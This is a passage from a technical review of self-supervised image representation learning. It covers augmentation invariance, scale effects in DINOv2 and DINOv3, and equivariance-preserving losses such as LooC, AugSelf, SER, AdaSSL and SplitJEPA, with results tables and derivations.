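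Assran and colleagues then trained MSN to favour clusters of unequal size. On iNaturalist, where some species are far more common than others, matching the true class frequencies raised species accuracy from 29.1% to 32.1%. A generic power law, which needs no labels, gave 30.1%. When MSN was trained on ImageNet, whose classes are balanced, the same power law cut its later accuracy on species from 41.9% to 22.0%. A wrong guess about the frequencies can therefore lower accuracy far more than a right one raises it.

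Wang and colleagues reach a more favourable conclusion about contrastive learning, proving that the supervised loss implied by InfoNCE approximates the balanced softmax, a loss that corrects for unequal class frequencies. Their proof describes how the loss treats classes through their average outputs, while the batch experiment shows that an encoder may not learn to separate the classes in the first place. Researchers still treat imbalance as a practical problem. *Unsupervised Contrastive Learning Using Out-Of-Distribution Data for Long-Tailed Dataset* (2025) uses unlabelled pictures from outside the dataset to balance the representation before contrastive training, and reports better results than earlier methods on four imbalanced datasets.

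## Is invariance what makes these methods work on large datasets?

Most of the encoders described so far learned from ImageNet's 1.3 million training images or fewer. At that scale, augmentations strongly affect accuracy. When cropping and resizing are the only augmentations, SimCLR's accuracy on ImageNet falls by 27.6 percentage points and BYOL's by 13.1. *Unsupervised Transformer Pre-Training for Images* (2025), a review of DINO and DINOv2, gives the standard explanation, which is that encoders learn invariance to changes of style from augmented views.

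The choice of augmentations matters for small, specialised datasets too. In *Self-Supervised Learning of Plant Image Representations*, Moummad et al. (2026) trained SimCLR on 213,550 photographs of 4,271 plant species. With crops and flips alone, SimCLR did much worse than supervised contrastive learning, which also counts photographs of the same species as positive pairs. Augmentations chosen for plants nearly closed the gap, and adding greyscaling or blur lowered accuracy.

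But an augmentation makes the two views in a pair differ, which trains invariance, and also gives the network pictures that aren't in the dataset. If colour distortion helps mainly by adding pictures, a large enough collection of real ones should be able to replace it.

### The same colours for both views

A 2024 experiment separated the two effects using DINOv2. DINOv2 trains a network to match, from any crop of a picture, the output that a slowly changing copy of the network gives for a large crop. It also hides some patches of the picture and trains the network to predict the copy's outputs for them. The researchers compared four recipes:

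| Recipe | What differs between two views of a picture | Colours the network sees |
|---|---|---|
| Full | Window, size and colours | Altered |
| Shared | Window and size | Altered |
| Crop and resize | Window and size | Original |
| Crop only | Window | Original |

The shared recipe draws one random colour change each time a picture is used and applies it to every view. A red heart might be green in both views one time and blue in both the next. The network sees hearts in many hues, but no positive pair joins a green heart to a blue one, so the loss doesn't reward the encoder for ignoring hue. The encoder can even use hue to match the views, a shortcut that colour distortion normally disrupts.

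The shared recipe was less accurate than the full one by 1.3 points after training on ImageNet, 1.0 points after training on a larger dataset, and 0.4 points after training on 142 million pictures. Enforcing invariance to colour changes therefore added little accuracy even on ImageNet, and almost none on the largest dataset. With enough data, the crop-only recipe also produced strong representations.

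The network trained without enforced invariance was only slightly less invariant than the one trained with the full recipe. The average cosine similarity between its outputs for altered copies of a picture was 0.64, compared with 0.69 for the full recipe. The experiment therefore shows that training doesn't have to enforce invariance to colour through positive pairs, but not that an encoder would do as well without any such invariance.

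The experiment also covers only one algorithm, and the outcome depended heavily on hyperparameters, the settings researchers choose before training. Accuracy was 46% with one set and 73.5% with another. A group that could do only a few runs might easily have concluded that the method needs its colour augmentations.

### Augmentation as extra data

Supervised training provides separate evidence that augmentation can stand in for data, because a network that learns from labels never has to match two views. Chou (2026), in *You May Be Running the Wrong Inception Crop*, trained 522 vision transformers on ImageNet with different crop sizes and training lengths. These are the accuracies, in per cent, for two settings of the smallest allowed crop:

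| Times the network sees each picture | Crops as small as 2.5% of the picture | Crops no smaller than 25% |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 67.1 | 69.7 |
| 90 | 76.8 | 77.2 |
| 300 | 79.8 | 78.9 |

Strong cropping hurts in short training and helps in long training, as we would expect if crops mainly keep the network from memorising pictures it has seen many times.

The largest self-supervised encoders rarely train on the same picture many times. *DINOv3* describes a million training steps with 4,096 pictures each, or about 4.1 billion draws. A tenth of the batches come from ImageNet alone, so each ImageNet picture comes up about 320 times. The other 3.7 billion draws come from a collection that includes 1,689 million pictures from the web, so the average web picture comes up about twice at most. Altered copies of a picture add much less variety when most pictures are new.

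At this scale, the choice of training images affects accuracy more than the choice between the two recipes, which differed by only 0.4 points. In a shorter DINOv3 training run, replacing raw web images with the final mixture of curated data raised linear-probe accuracy on ImageNet from 84.8% to 87.2%, and accuracy on iNaturalist species from 70.1% to 87.0%.

### Crops still make positive pairs

All four recipes in the 2024 experiment kept random crops, so the network still learned to give similar outputs for different crops of the same image. In *Two Global Crops Suffice*, Sunagad, Jesslen and Kortylewski (2026) instead kept the colour changes in every run and varied how the crops were paired.

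They trained a vision transformer on ImageNet for 100 epochs. To measure accuracy, they gave each test picture the label suggested by its ten nearest neighbours in the representation. They also tested whether the outputs for individual patches could match corresponding points on different objects, such as the left ears of two dogs. In the table, a large crop covers at least 32% of the picture, and the scores are percentages:

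| Views that training pulls together | Accuracy | Matched points |
|---|---|---|
| Two large crops and eight small ones | 79.1 | 32.0 |
| Two large crops | 72.4 | 31.2 |
| One large crop and eight small ones | 47.0 | 10.6 |
| One large crop in four colour versions | 22.4 | 20.1 |
| Large crops from two pictures of the same class | 31.0 | 7.3 |

A network trained for invariance to colour and blur alone learned little about classes, as the fourth row shows. Together with the 2024 result, this suggests that these methods work mainly because of differences in the viewing window. However, Sunagad and colleagues trained only on ImageNet, and they kept the colour changes because networks need them at that scale.

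The last row is surprising because pairing different pictures of the same class links them directly, without a chain of shared views. The failure may be specific to this recipe, since supervised contrastive learning works with such pairs, as it did on the plant photographs.

How much the crops should overlap depends on the task. When Sunagad and colleagues gave both crops the same fixed size, classification accuracy peaked when each crop covered 40% of the picture. Matching points on different objects worked best at 60%, and matching points on the same object seen from another viewpoint worked best at 72%. Two square crops placed at random in a square picture share on average 65% of their area when each covers 40% of the picture, 82% when each covers 60%, and 88% when each covers 72%. Training on crops that overlap less makes the encoder ignore more of the differences between parts of a picture.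 That helps it recognise the class, but matching an ear with an ear requires it to tell parts apart.

### Matching views or predicting them

Even with crops, training may not work by making representations invariant. The evidence comes from BYOL, which has a small predictor network between the encoder and the target. De Plaen, Jha and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Supervised Learning with a Multi-Task Latent Space Objective*, trained a ResNet-50 with BYOL on ImageNet. A linear probe reached 70.7% accuracy with the full set of augmentations, 55.3% with cropping alone, and 33.8% with everything except cropping.

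They then replaced all the augmentations with cutout, which blanks out a random region of the picture. Accuracy was 46.8% when they masked the trained network's input but not the target picture, and 3.4% when they masked both. Both versions reward invariance to masking, but only the first requires the network to predict the representation of a complete picture from an incomplete one, which De Plaen and colleagues consider the reason it works.

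They explain small crops in the same way. Matching a large crop to another large crop mostly rewards invariance, but matching a patch of fur to a whole dog requires the network to infer what the rest of the picture shows. BYOL's single predictor had to do both jobs, and earlier researchers had found that adding small crops made its training unstable. De Plaen and colleagues gave each type of view $v$ its own predictor $q_v$ and minimised

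$$\sum_v \lambda_v\,\mathbb{E}\,\lVert q_v(z_v) - z_{\text{large}}\rVert^2,$$

where $z_v$ is the output for the view, $z_{\text{large}}$ is the target's output for a large crop, and $\lambda_v$ is a weight. Accuracy rose from 70.7% to 74.7% with four small crops added. Adding two more large crops instead, which gives more pairs of the old type, raised it only to 71.7%.

This loss can be low even when $z_v$ and $z_{\text{large}}$ differ, since the predictor can convert one into the other. Suppose a small crop shows only the tip of a red heart. The crop must contain enough information to predict the hue and shape of the whole heart, but the encoder can also represent that the crop shows a tip. A low loss therefore requires the representations to share information, which is a weaker condition than invariance.

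MAE and I-JEPA learn only by filling in hidden content and don't pair augmented views. De Plaen and colleagues collected results for these and other methods, using vision transformers of the same size trained on ImageNet. A linear probe reached 68.0% accuracy on MAE and 72.9% on I-JEPA, compared with 78.2% on DINO, which matches augmented views, and 79.5% on iBOT, which combines matching with prediction. So an encoder can learn a good deal about classes without augmented pairs, but pairs make the classes easier to read from the representation. The gap between MAE and DINO is much wider with a nearest-neighbour classifier, which scored 27.1% on MAE and 76.1% on DINO.

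### When more data can't replace the right augmentation

Data may be able to replace colour pairs, but *Joint-Embedding vs Reconstruction* (Van Assel, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) proves that, in linear networks, no amount of data can replace every augmentation. The paper compares two families of methods. Joint-embedding methods, such as SimCLR, VICReg and DINO, match the representations of two views. Reconstruction methods, such as MAE, rebuild the original input from an altered copy.

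Their data have $k$ important directions, which matter for later tasks, and a number of irrelevant ones that contain only noise. Let $c_i$ be how much samples vary along direction $i$, and let $a_i$ be the variance that augmentation adds there. A linear encoder with $k$ outputs keeps the $k$ directions with the highest scores, which are

$$\frac{c_i}{c_i+a_i}\ \text{ for joint embedding}\qquad\text{and}\qquad\frac{c_i}{\sqrt{c_i+a_i}}\ \text{ for reconstruction}.$$

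The first score is a proportion, so it doesn't depend on the feature's size. The second grows with the feature's size, because a network that rebuilds the input must reproduce the large features accurately. In either case, the encoder drops the noise only if every irrelevant direction scores lower than every important one.

Suppose shape is the important feature, with a variance of 1, and cropping adds 0.25 to it. Shape then scores 0.8 for joint embedding and 0.89 for reconstruction. Hue is irrelevant, and only a dedicated colour augmentation changes it. The table shows how much variance that augmentation must add, as a multiple of the natural variance of hue, before an encoder with one output prefers shape:

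| Natural variance of hue | Joint embedding | Reconstruction |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | More than 0.25 | None needed |
| 1 | More than 0.25 | More than 0.25 |
| 4 | More than 0.25 | More than 4 |

Reconstruction needs less help from augmentation when the irrelevant feature is weak, and joint embedding needs less when it is strong. More samples don't change these thresholds, because they only make the estimate of hue's variance more precise. With enough labelled samples, though, a supervised linear classifier's weight on hue shrinks to zero whatever the augmentation, because hue is unrelated to the labels.

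Van Assel and colleagues confirmed these predictions with linear networks on handwritten digits and other data with added noise. They then tested deep networks on a 100-category subset of ImageNet with corrupted pictures. These are linear-probe accuracies, in per cent, at the mildest and the most severe corruption:

| Method | Pixelation | Random noise | Zoom blur |
|---|---|---|---|
| BYOL (joint embedding) | 66.7 → 58.7 | 67.2 → 56.4 | 70.1 → 63.8 |
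| DINO (joint embedding) | 68.7 → 60.2 | 67.6 → 59.0 | 69.4 → 64.9 |
| MAE (reconstruction) | 64.9 → 46.8 | 61.6 → 44.8 | 64.1 → 51.3 |

MAE lost about a quarter of its accuracy on average, while BYOL and DINO each lost about a tenth. This agrees with the theorem, but the standard recipes for BYOL and DINO blur the training images and MAE's doesn't, which may explain part of their advantage on zoom blur. In another test, heavy fog on CIFAR-10 images made the classes less distinct in VICReg's representation but not in a supervised network's. Adding light fog to VICReg's augmentations separated the classes better.

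The theorem and the 2024 experiment seem to conflict, since the theorem requires matching augmentations at any sample size, while the experiment found that colour pairs matter less as data grow. The number of outputs may explain the difference. The theorem's encoder has exactly as many outputs as there are important features, so it can represent hue only in place of shape. A large vision transformer has a thousand or more outputs and can represent both. The linear probe then learns from labels to ignore hue, and more samples do help in this supervised case. Without labels, as in a nearest-neighbour search, an irrelevant feature in the representation could still do harm.

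### What the largest encoders still use

Developers still use the old augmentations. The public DINOv3 recipe for ImageNet includes colour distortion, greyscaling, blur, flips, solarisation (which inverts bright pixels) and crops of several sizes. *Growing to See* (Karimi Mamaghan, Kapl and colleagues, 2026) adapted this recipe for its experiments. Since the recipe is for 1.3 million pictures, keeping the colour changes is consistent with the 2024 results.

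For the full model, with 6.7 billion parameters, the DINOv3 paper specifies two large and eight small crops per picture. In half of the large crops, training also hides 10% to 50% of the patches and trains the network to predict their representations. Another augmentation leaves the pixels unchanged but randomly rescales the patch coordinates by a factor between 0.5 and 2, to make the network robust to changes in resolution. A small penalty spreads the outputs apart. Because the recipe combines invariance to the viewing window with prediction, its results can't show how much each contributes. Sunagad and colleagues left DINOv3 out of their tests because it was too large for their computing budget.

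Long training on this recipe also made the network worse at segmentation, which means labelling every pixel with the object it belongs to. DINOv3 reports that the outputs for individual patches grew more similar to the output for the whole picture as training went on. A loss that matches small crops to large ones could have this effect, since it rewards the network for giving a patch of fur a similar output to the whole dog. DINOv3 counters this with the additional loss that stabilises local features, which keeps the similarities between patches close to those in an earlier version of the same network, from before the local detail had faded.

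## Can a representation keep what invariance would discard?

DINOv3's additional loss preserves local detail that its main loss degrades. Other methods similarly add a loss to limit what invariance discards. They still train the encoder to match views, but the added loss stays high unless the encoder also keeps information that the augmentations change. An ordinary encoder often keeps some of this information before the projector, but its loss doesn't require it to.

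### One space for each augmentation

In *What Should Not Be Contrastive in Contrastive Learning*, Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2020) attached several projectors to one encoder. The outputs of one projector must be invariant to every augmentation, as in SimCLR. The outputs of each other projector must be invariant to all augmentations except one, which is different for each projector.

Suppose the augmentations are shifts and hue changes, and the anchor is a green heart on the left. Training makes three more views of the same picture:

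- a blue heart on the right, with both settings drawn afresh;
- a green heart on the right, with the hue copied from the anchor;
- an orange heart on the left, with the position copied from the anchor.

In the hue space, the green heart on the right is the positive. The blue and orange hearts are negatives, alongside views of other pictures. In the position space, the orange heart on the left is the positive. If $z_i$ is the anchor's output in the space for augmentation $i$, and $z_i^{(j)}$ is the output for view $j$ of the same picture, the loss in that space is

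$$\ell_i = -\log\frac{e^{z_i\cdot z_i^{(i)}/\tau}}{\sum_{j=0}^{n} e^{z_i\cdot z_i^{(j)}/\tau} + \sum_{\text{other pictures}} e^{z_i\cdot z^-_i/\tau}}.$$

The method, called LooC, averages this loss over the $n$ augmentations together with an ordinary InfoNCE loss for the fully invariant space. Merging a green heart with a blue one raises the loss in the hue space, so the shared encoder has to keep hue, and it has to keep position for the same reason.

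Giving both views the same augmentation setting is not enough, because the encoder can then keep a feature but is not penalised for dropping it. Xiao and colleagues tested this with rotation, using MoCo on the 100-category subset of ImageNet. A linear probe identified which of four rotations had been applied to a picture with 61.1% accuracy when training included no rotations, 43.3% when the two views were rotated independently, and 45.5% when both had the same rotation. With their method, LooC, accuracy was 65.2%.

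LooC also did better than plain MoCo on tasks that depend on fine detail. With spaces for colour and rotation, accuracy rose from 36.2% to 44.0% on 1,010 species, from 36.7% to 39.6% on bird species, and from 77.3% to 80.8% on 102 kinds of flower with ten labelled examples of each. Accuracy on the 100 ImageNet categories fell from 81.0% to 79.2%. Joining the features of the separate branches recovered that loss, but a fair comparison then has to give MoCo the same branches and augmentations. With three augmentations, this expanded MoCo scored 43.4% on the 1,010 species and LooC scored 45.9%, so much of the gain over plain MoCo came from the larger network and the added augmentations. *Leave-One-EquiVariant* (2024) applies the same design to music.

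### Predicting how two views differ

LooC needs one more view of every picture for each augmentation. AugSelf, which Lee, Lee and colleagues (2021), in *Improving Transferability of Representations via Augmentation-Aware Self-Supervision*, introduced, uses the usual two. A small network $\phi_a$ looks at both representations and predicts how the settings $\omega^a$ of augmentation $a$ differ:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{match}} + \lambda\sum_a \mathcal{L}_a\big(\phi_a(f(v_1), f(v_2)),\ \omega_1^a-\omega_2^a\big).$$

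The settings are the position and size of the window for crops, and the changes in brightness, contrast, saturation and hue for colour distortion. If one view turns the heart's hue by 30° and the other turns it by −20°, the target for hue is the difference, 50°, and the network can predict it only if both representations encode the hue of their views.

Lee and colleagues trained a ResNet on STL-10 with SimSiam, a method without negatives, and added the predictions one at a time. These are linear-probe accuracies, in per cent:

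| What the network also predicts | STL-10 objects | Food | Flowers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 85.2 | 34.0 | 59.2 |
| Crop difference | 86.0 | 35.7 | 62.1 |
| Colour difference | 85.6 | 40.3 | 71.1 |
| Both | 85.7 | 41.6 | 72.2 |

Predicting the colour difference helped most on food and flowers, where colour matters, and did no harm on ordinary objects. Predicting both differences also cut the error in locating birds with a bounding box by about a quarter. With a larger network and better training data, the gain on flowers shrank to 2.6 points, and accuracy on car models fell slightly.

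The two objectives have different effects. When Lee and colleagues dropped the matching loss and trained on colour prediction alone, accuracy was 54.4% on flowers, not far below SimSiam's, but only 61.1% on STL-10 objects.

### From sensitivity to equivariance

AugSelf makes the encoder sensitive to an augmentation. Equivariance asks for more, namely that the representation change in a predictable way. Dangovski, Jing and colleagues (2021), in *Equivariant Contrastive Learning*, write it as

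$$f(T_g(x)) = T'_g(f(x)),$$

where $T_g$ transforms the picture and $T'_g$ is a fixed transformation of the representation. Invariance is the special case in which $T'_g$ does nothing.

Their method rotates a small crop by 0°, 90°, 180° or 270° and trains the encoder so that the rotation can be predicted from its output, while the usual loss keeps it invariant to the standard augmentations. On CIFAR-10, this raised SimCLR's accuracy from 92.0% to 94.1%. Training for invariance to rotation instead lowered it to 86.3%. Among the seven transformations tested, invariance worked better for horizontal flips and greyscaling, and sensitivity worked better for rotations, vertical flips, shuffled tiles, blur and inverted colours. On ImageNet, predicting rotations raised the accuracy of three methods by 0.5 to 1.3 percentage points.

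A network can predict a rotation from one picture only because photographs are usually upright. To prove that a suitable equivariant encoder exists, Dangovski and colleagues similarly assume that the dataset contains only one member of each orbit. Hue in the toy example violates this assumption, because a blue heart may be an original or a recoloured red one, and no network can determine which from one picture. AugSelf avoids the problem by comparing two views of the same picture.

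Predicting a rotation doesn't guarantee that the representation changes in an orderly way, and researchers often use "equivariance" loosely. *Understanding the Role of Equivariance in Self-supervised Learning* (2024), for instance, measures it by how much information the representation carries about the augmentation. Yerxa, Feather and colleagues (2024), in *Contrastive-Equivariant Self-Supervised Learning Improves Alignment with Primate Visual Area IT*, asked for more structure without using the augmentation's settings at all. They apply the same two random augmentations, A and B, to two different pictures, and minimise

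$$(1-\lambda)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{match}} + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}\big(\tilde z_1^A-\tilde z_1^B,\ \tilde z_2^A-\tilde z_2^B\big),$$

where $\tilde z$ comes from a second projector and $\mathcal{L}$ is the same kind of loss as the matching term. If A and B turn the hue of a heart and a square by the same amounts, the heart's output and the square's output should move by the same vector. A different pair of augmentations should produce a different vector.

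Yerxa and colleagues wanted a better model of the inferior temporal cortex (IT), a brain region that monkeys and people use to recognise objects. Neurons there respond to what an object is, but together they also carry information about its pose and viewing conditions. They trained 21 networks, using three methods and seven values of $\lambda$, and tested how well a linear model could predict recordings from macaque IT from each network's representation. For every method and each of four sets of recordings, at least one network with the added loss beat the purely invariant one. Changing $\lambda$ affected the score about four times as much as changing the method. After longer training, the best network explained 53.6% of the explainable variance, more than any of about 250 public models.

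On the only recordings that used colour images, the networks' match with IT correlated closely (0.91) with how well they encoded changes of hue. This is evidence that the brain keeps some of what standard training discards, but it doesn't show that keeping this information helps with classification. With training on the 100-category subset of ImageNet, the added loss improved accuracy in most of 18 comparisons on new datasets. But with training on all of ImageNet, it improved accuracy in five and reduced it in nine.

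### What the added objective costs

Invariance and equivariance conflict when both apply to the same output. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Equivariance Regularization for Invariant Self-Supervised Learning*, measured the conflict in a small vision transformer with 12 layers, trained on ImageNet with MoCo-v3. A transformer has an output for each patch of the picture at every layer, so a quarter turn of the picture should rotate the grid of patch outputs by a quarter turn. Their loss, SER, enforces this for rotations, flips and changes of scale, and leaves out crops, which have no inverse. They varied the layer at which it acts:

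| Where the equivariance loss acts | ImageNet accuracy (%) | Equivariance to rotation at the last layer (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | 68.4 | 0.80 |
| Layer 3 | 69.3 | 0.84 |
| Layer 9 | 68.7 | 0.89 |
| Layer 12 | 68.2 | 0.92 |

Applying the equivariance loss closer to the output makes the final representation more equivariant and the classifier less accurate. When the loss is applied at layer 3, the network can record where the heart is and which way it points, and later layers can still discard both. Object detection in everyday scenes, which depends on position, improved by 1.7 points of mean average precision. A control with the equivariance loss switched off reached 68.8% accuracy on ImageNet, so nearly half of the gain there came from changes to the augmentations.

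In the same setup, AugSelf lowered ImageNet accuracy to 67.6%. Moving its loss to layer 3 raised accuracy to 68.2%, still just below the network without AugSelf. *Soft Task-Aware Routing of Experts for Equivariant Representation Learning* (2025) identifies another drawback, that the invariant and equivariant parts of a network tend to learn the same features unless training coordinates them.

| Method | What training must know | Added work | Effect on ImageNet categories |
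|---|---|---|---|
| LooC | Which views share a setting | One more view per augmentation | −1.8 points (100 categories) |
| AugSelf | The settings of each augmentation | A small predictor | +1.4 points (100 categories), −0.9 (all) |
| Rotation prediction | The rotation | Four small rotated crops | +0.5 to +1.3 points |
| Yerxa and colleagues' loss | Which pictures had the same augmentations | No more views | No gain |
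| SER | The rotation, flip and scaling | 0.8% more computation | +0.8 points |

The networks and training recipes differ, so readers can't use the last column to rank the methods. The column does show that keeping the discarded information brings at most small gains on the task for which researchers chose the standard augmentations.

### A ruler for each orbit

These losses recover less of the manifold than they seem to. Treat hue as an ordinary number, and let an encoder output

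$$\text{hue} + c(\text{shape}, \text{size}),$$

where $c$ is any function at all. For two views of one heart, $c$ is the same, so it cancels when a network compares them. AugSelf can predict the difference in hue perfectly, and Yerxa and colleagues' difference vectors agree perfectly, whatever $c$ is. Each orbit gets a ruler for measuring hue, but nothing makes the rulers start from the same point. Two red hearts of almost the same size could have very different outputs, and a linear probe trained on all hearts could fail to read the hue.

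The test in which Yerxa and colleagues decoded augmentation settings can't detect such misalignment, because their regression takes an original picture together with its altered copy. AugSelf's results on flowers are better evidence, since a probe gets one flower at a time and has to compare colours across flowers. The representations must be aligned to some extent in practice, probably because training on one picture also changes the features of similar pictures. AugSelf also generalised beyond its own augmentations. A probe on its features could tell which of six ways someone had reordered the colour channels with 60.5% accuracy, against 24.7% for SimSiam, although neither model was trained on such pictures.

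These methods can preserve information only about the kinds of change an augmentation makes. Colour distortion recolours the whole picture, so it doesn't reproduce the effect of a lamp lighting one side of an object. Capturing changes in lighting or viewpoint requires pairs of pictures that differ in the ways real scenes do.

### Inferring what differs

Two frames of a video or two photographs of one person can form a positive pair, but the changes between them are not recorded. Plain InfoNCE tends to discard whatever varies most within pairs, such as the position of a heart that moves unpredictably between frames.

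Zhang, Ghaemi and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Supervised Learning from Structural Invariance*, introduce a variable $r$ for whatever differs between the two pictures and infer it from the pair. Their method, AdaSSL, uses $r$ to edit the representation of one picture, then matches the result to the representation of the other:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{match}}\big(t(f(x), r),\ f(x^+)\big) + \beta\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{reg}}(r).$$

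If $r$ encodes "ten pixels to the right", the encoder can keep the heart's position and still match the frames. Without the penalty $\mathcal{L}_{\text{reg}}$, $r$ could copy the second frame's representation. One version of the penalty limits how much information $r$ contains beyond what the first frame predicts, and another limits how many entries of $r$ are non-zero.

Zhang and colleagues tested this on rendered teapots with ten known factors, including position, spotlight and hue. To make a pair, they drew two random settings of the factors and copied some values from one to the other, so every factor varied in some pairs, much as the diversity condition requires. The average $R^2$ for linear recovery of the factors was 0.34 for InfoNCE with standard augmentations, 0.82 for InfoNCE with the new pairs, and 0.93 for AdaSSL with a linear edit. Most of the improvement came from the pairs.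 The simplest edit, which adds $r$, scored lower, at 0.89, but was better at giving each factor its own coordinate.

On photographs, the benefit was much smaller. The training pairs were different pictures of the same celebrity, and the probes tested for 40 facial attributes, such as hair colour, in people the network hadn't seen. With weak augmentations, the F1 score was 0.27 for standard pairs, 0.55 for InfoNCE on the new pairs and 0.58 for AdaSSL. With strong augmentations, the scores were 0.597, 0.578 and 0.601, in the same order. An encoder that received the true differences in attributes as $r$ scored 0.68, so inferring $r$ recovered only part of what the pairs contain. Combining BYOL with the version that has few non-zero entries also gave worse results than BYOL alone. AdaSSL comes with no proof that it recovers the factors.

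### Separating the blocks

*SplitJEPA* does have a proof, under stricter assumptions. It builds on the theorem of Klindt and colleagues, which recovers Gaussian factors up to a rotation or reflection $Q$ from pairs in which every factor varies slightly. Such a rotation can still mix the heart's size with its position. To separate them, SplitJEPA uses another set of pairs, which share the invariant factors $z_H$ while the varying factors $z_L$ change. Split the output into two blocks of matching sizes:

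$$\begin{pmatrix} r_H\\ r_L\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} A_{11} & A_{12}\\ A_{21} & A_{22}\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} z_H\\ z_L\end{pmatrix}.$$

1. Within one of these pairs, $z_H$ is the same, so the two values of $r_H$ differ by exactly $A_{12}\,\Delta z_L$.
2. Training makes the two values of $r_H$ agree. If the changes $\Delta z_L$ cover every direction across the pairs, this is possible only if $A_{12}=0$.
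3. The rows of $Q$ are perpendicular and have length 1, so $A_{11}$ must then be a rotation or reflection itself.
4. The columns of $Q$ also have length 1. $A_{11}$ already accounts for all of that length in its columns, so $A_{21}=0$.

For the heart, $r_H$ then contains only the size, and $r_L$ contains the two position coordinates, possibly mixed by a rotation. The condition in step 2 can easily fail. If the heart always moves right and down by equal amounts, the difference between its two position coordinates never changes, and the encoder may encode that difference as an invariant factor.

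Weak variation in $z_L$ is also a problem. If the two values of $r_H$ differ by an average squared distance of $\varepsilon$, and $z_L$ varies by at least $\mu$ in every direction, the size of $A_{12}$ is at most $\sqrt{\varepsilon/\mu}$. With $\varepsilon = 0.0004$, this limit is 0.1 for $\mu = 0.04$ but 1 for $\mu = 0.0004$, which rules out very little.

In simulations, the researchers kept one encoder fixed and changed only how they split its output. The full output held nearly all the information about the factors in every case, with an $R^2$ of 0.998. The invariant block recovered its own factors with an $R^2$ of 0.998 when the pairs were correct and 0.713 when they were shuffled.

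They also trained simulated robot arms to push or pick up a cube. The training pairs were matched moments from different attempts and views of one moment from two cameras. When the camera moved at test time, the pushing robot succeeded in 71.5% of trials using the invariant block alone, and in 25.0% using features trained without the split. With both blocks it succeeded in 75.3%, so it could keep the varying factors and still cope with the new view. The robot picking up the cube succeeded in only about 30% of trials with the moved camera. Both tasks are small and simulated, and the method requires knowing in advance how many factors belong in each block. People must also choose pairs that share the right factors.
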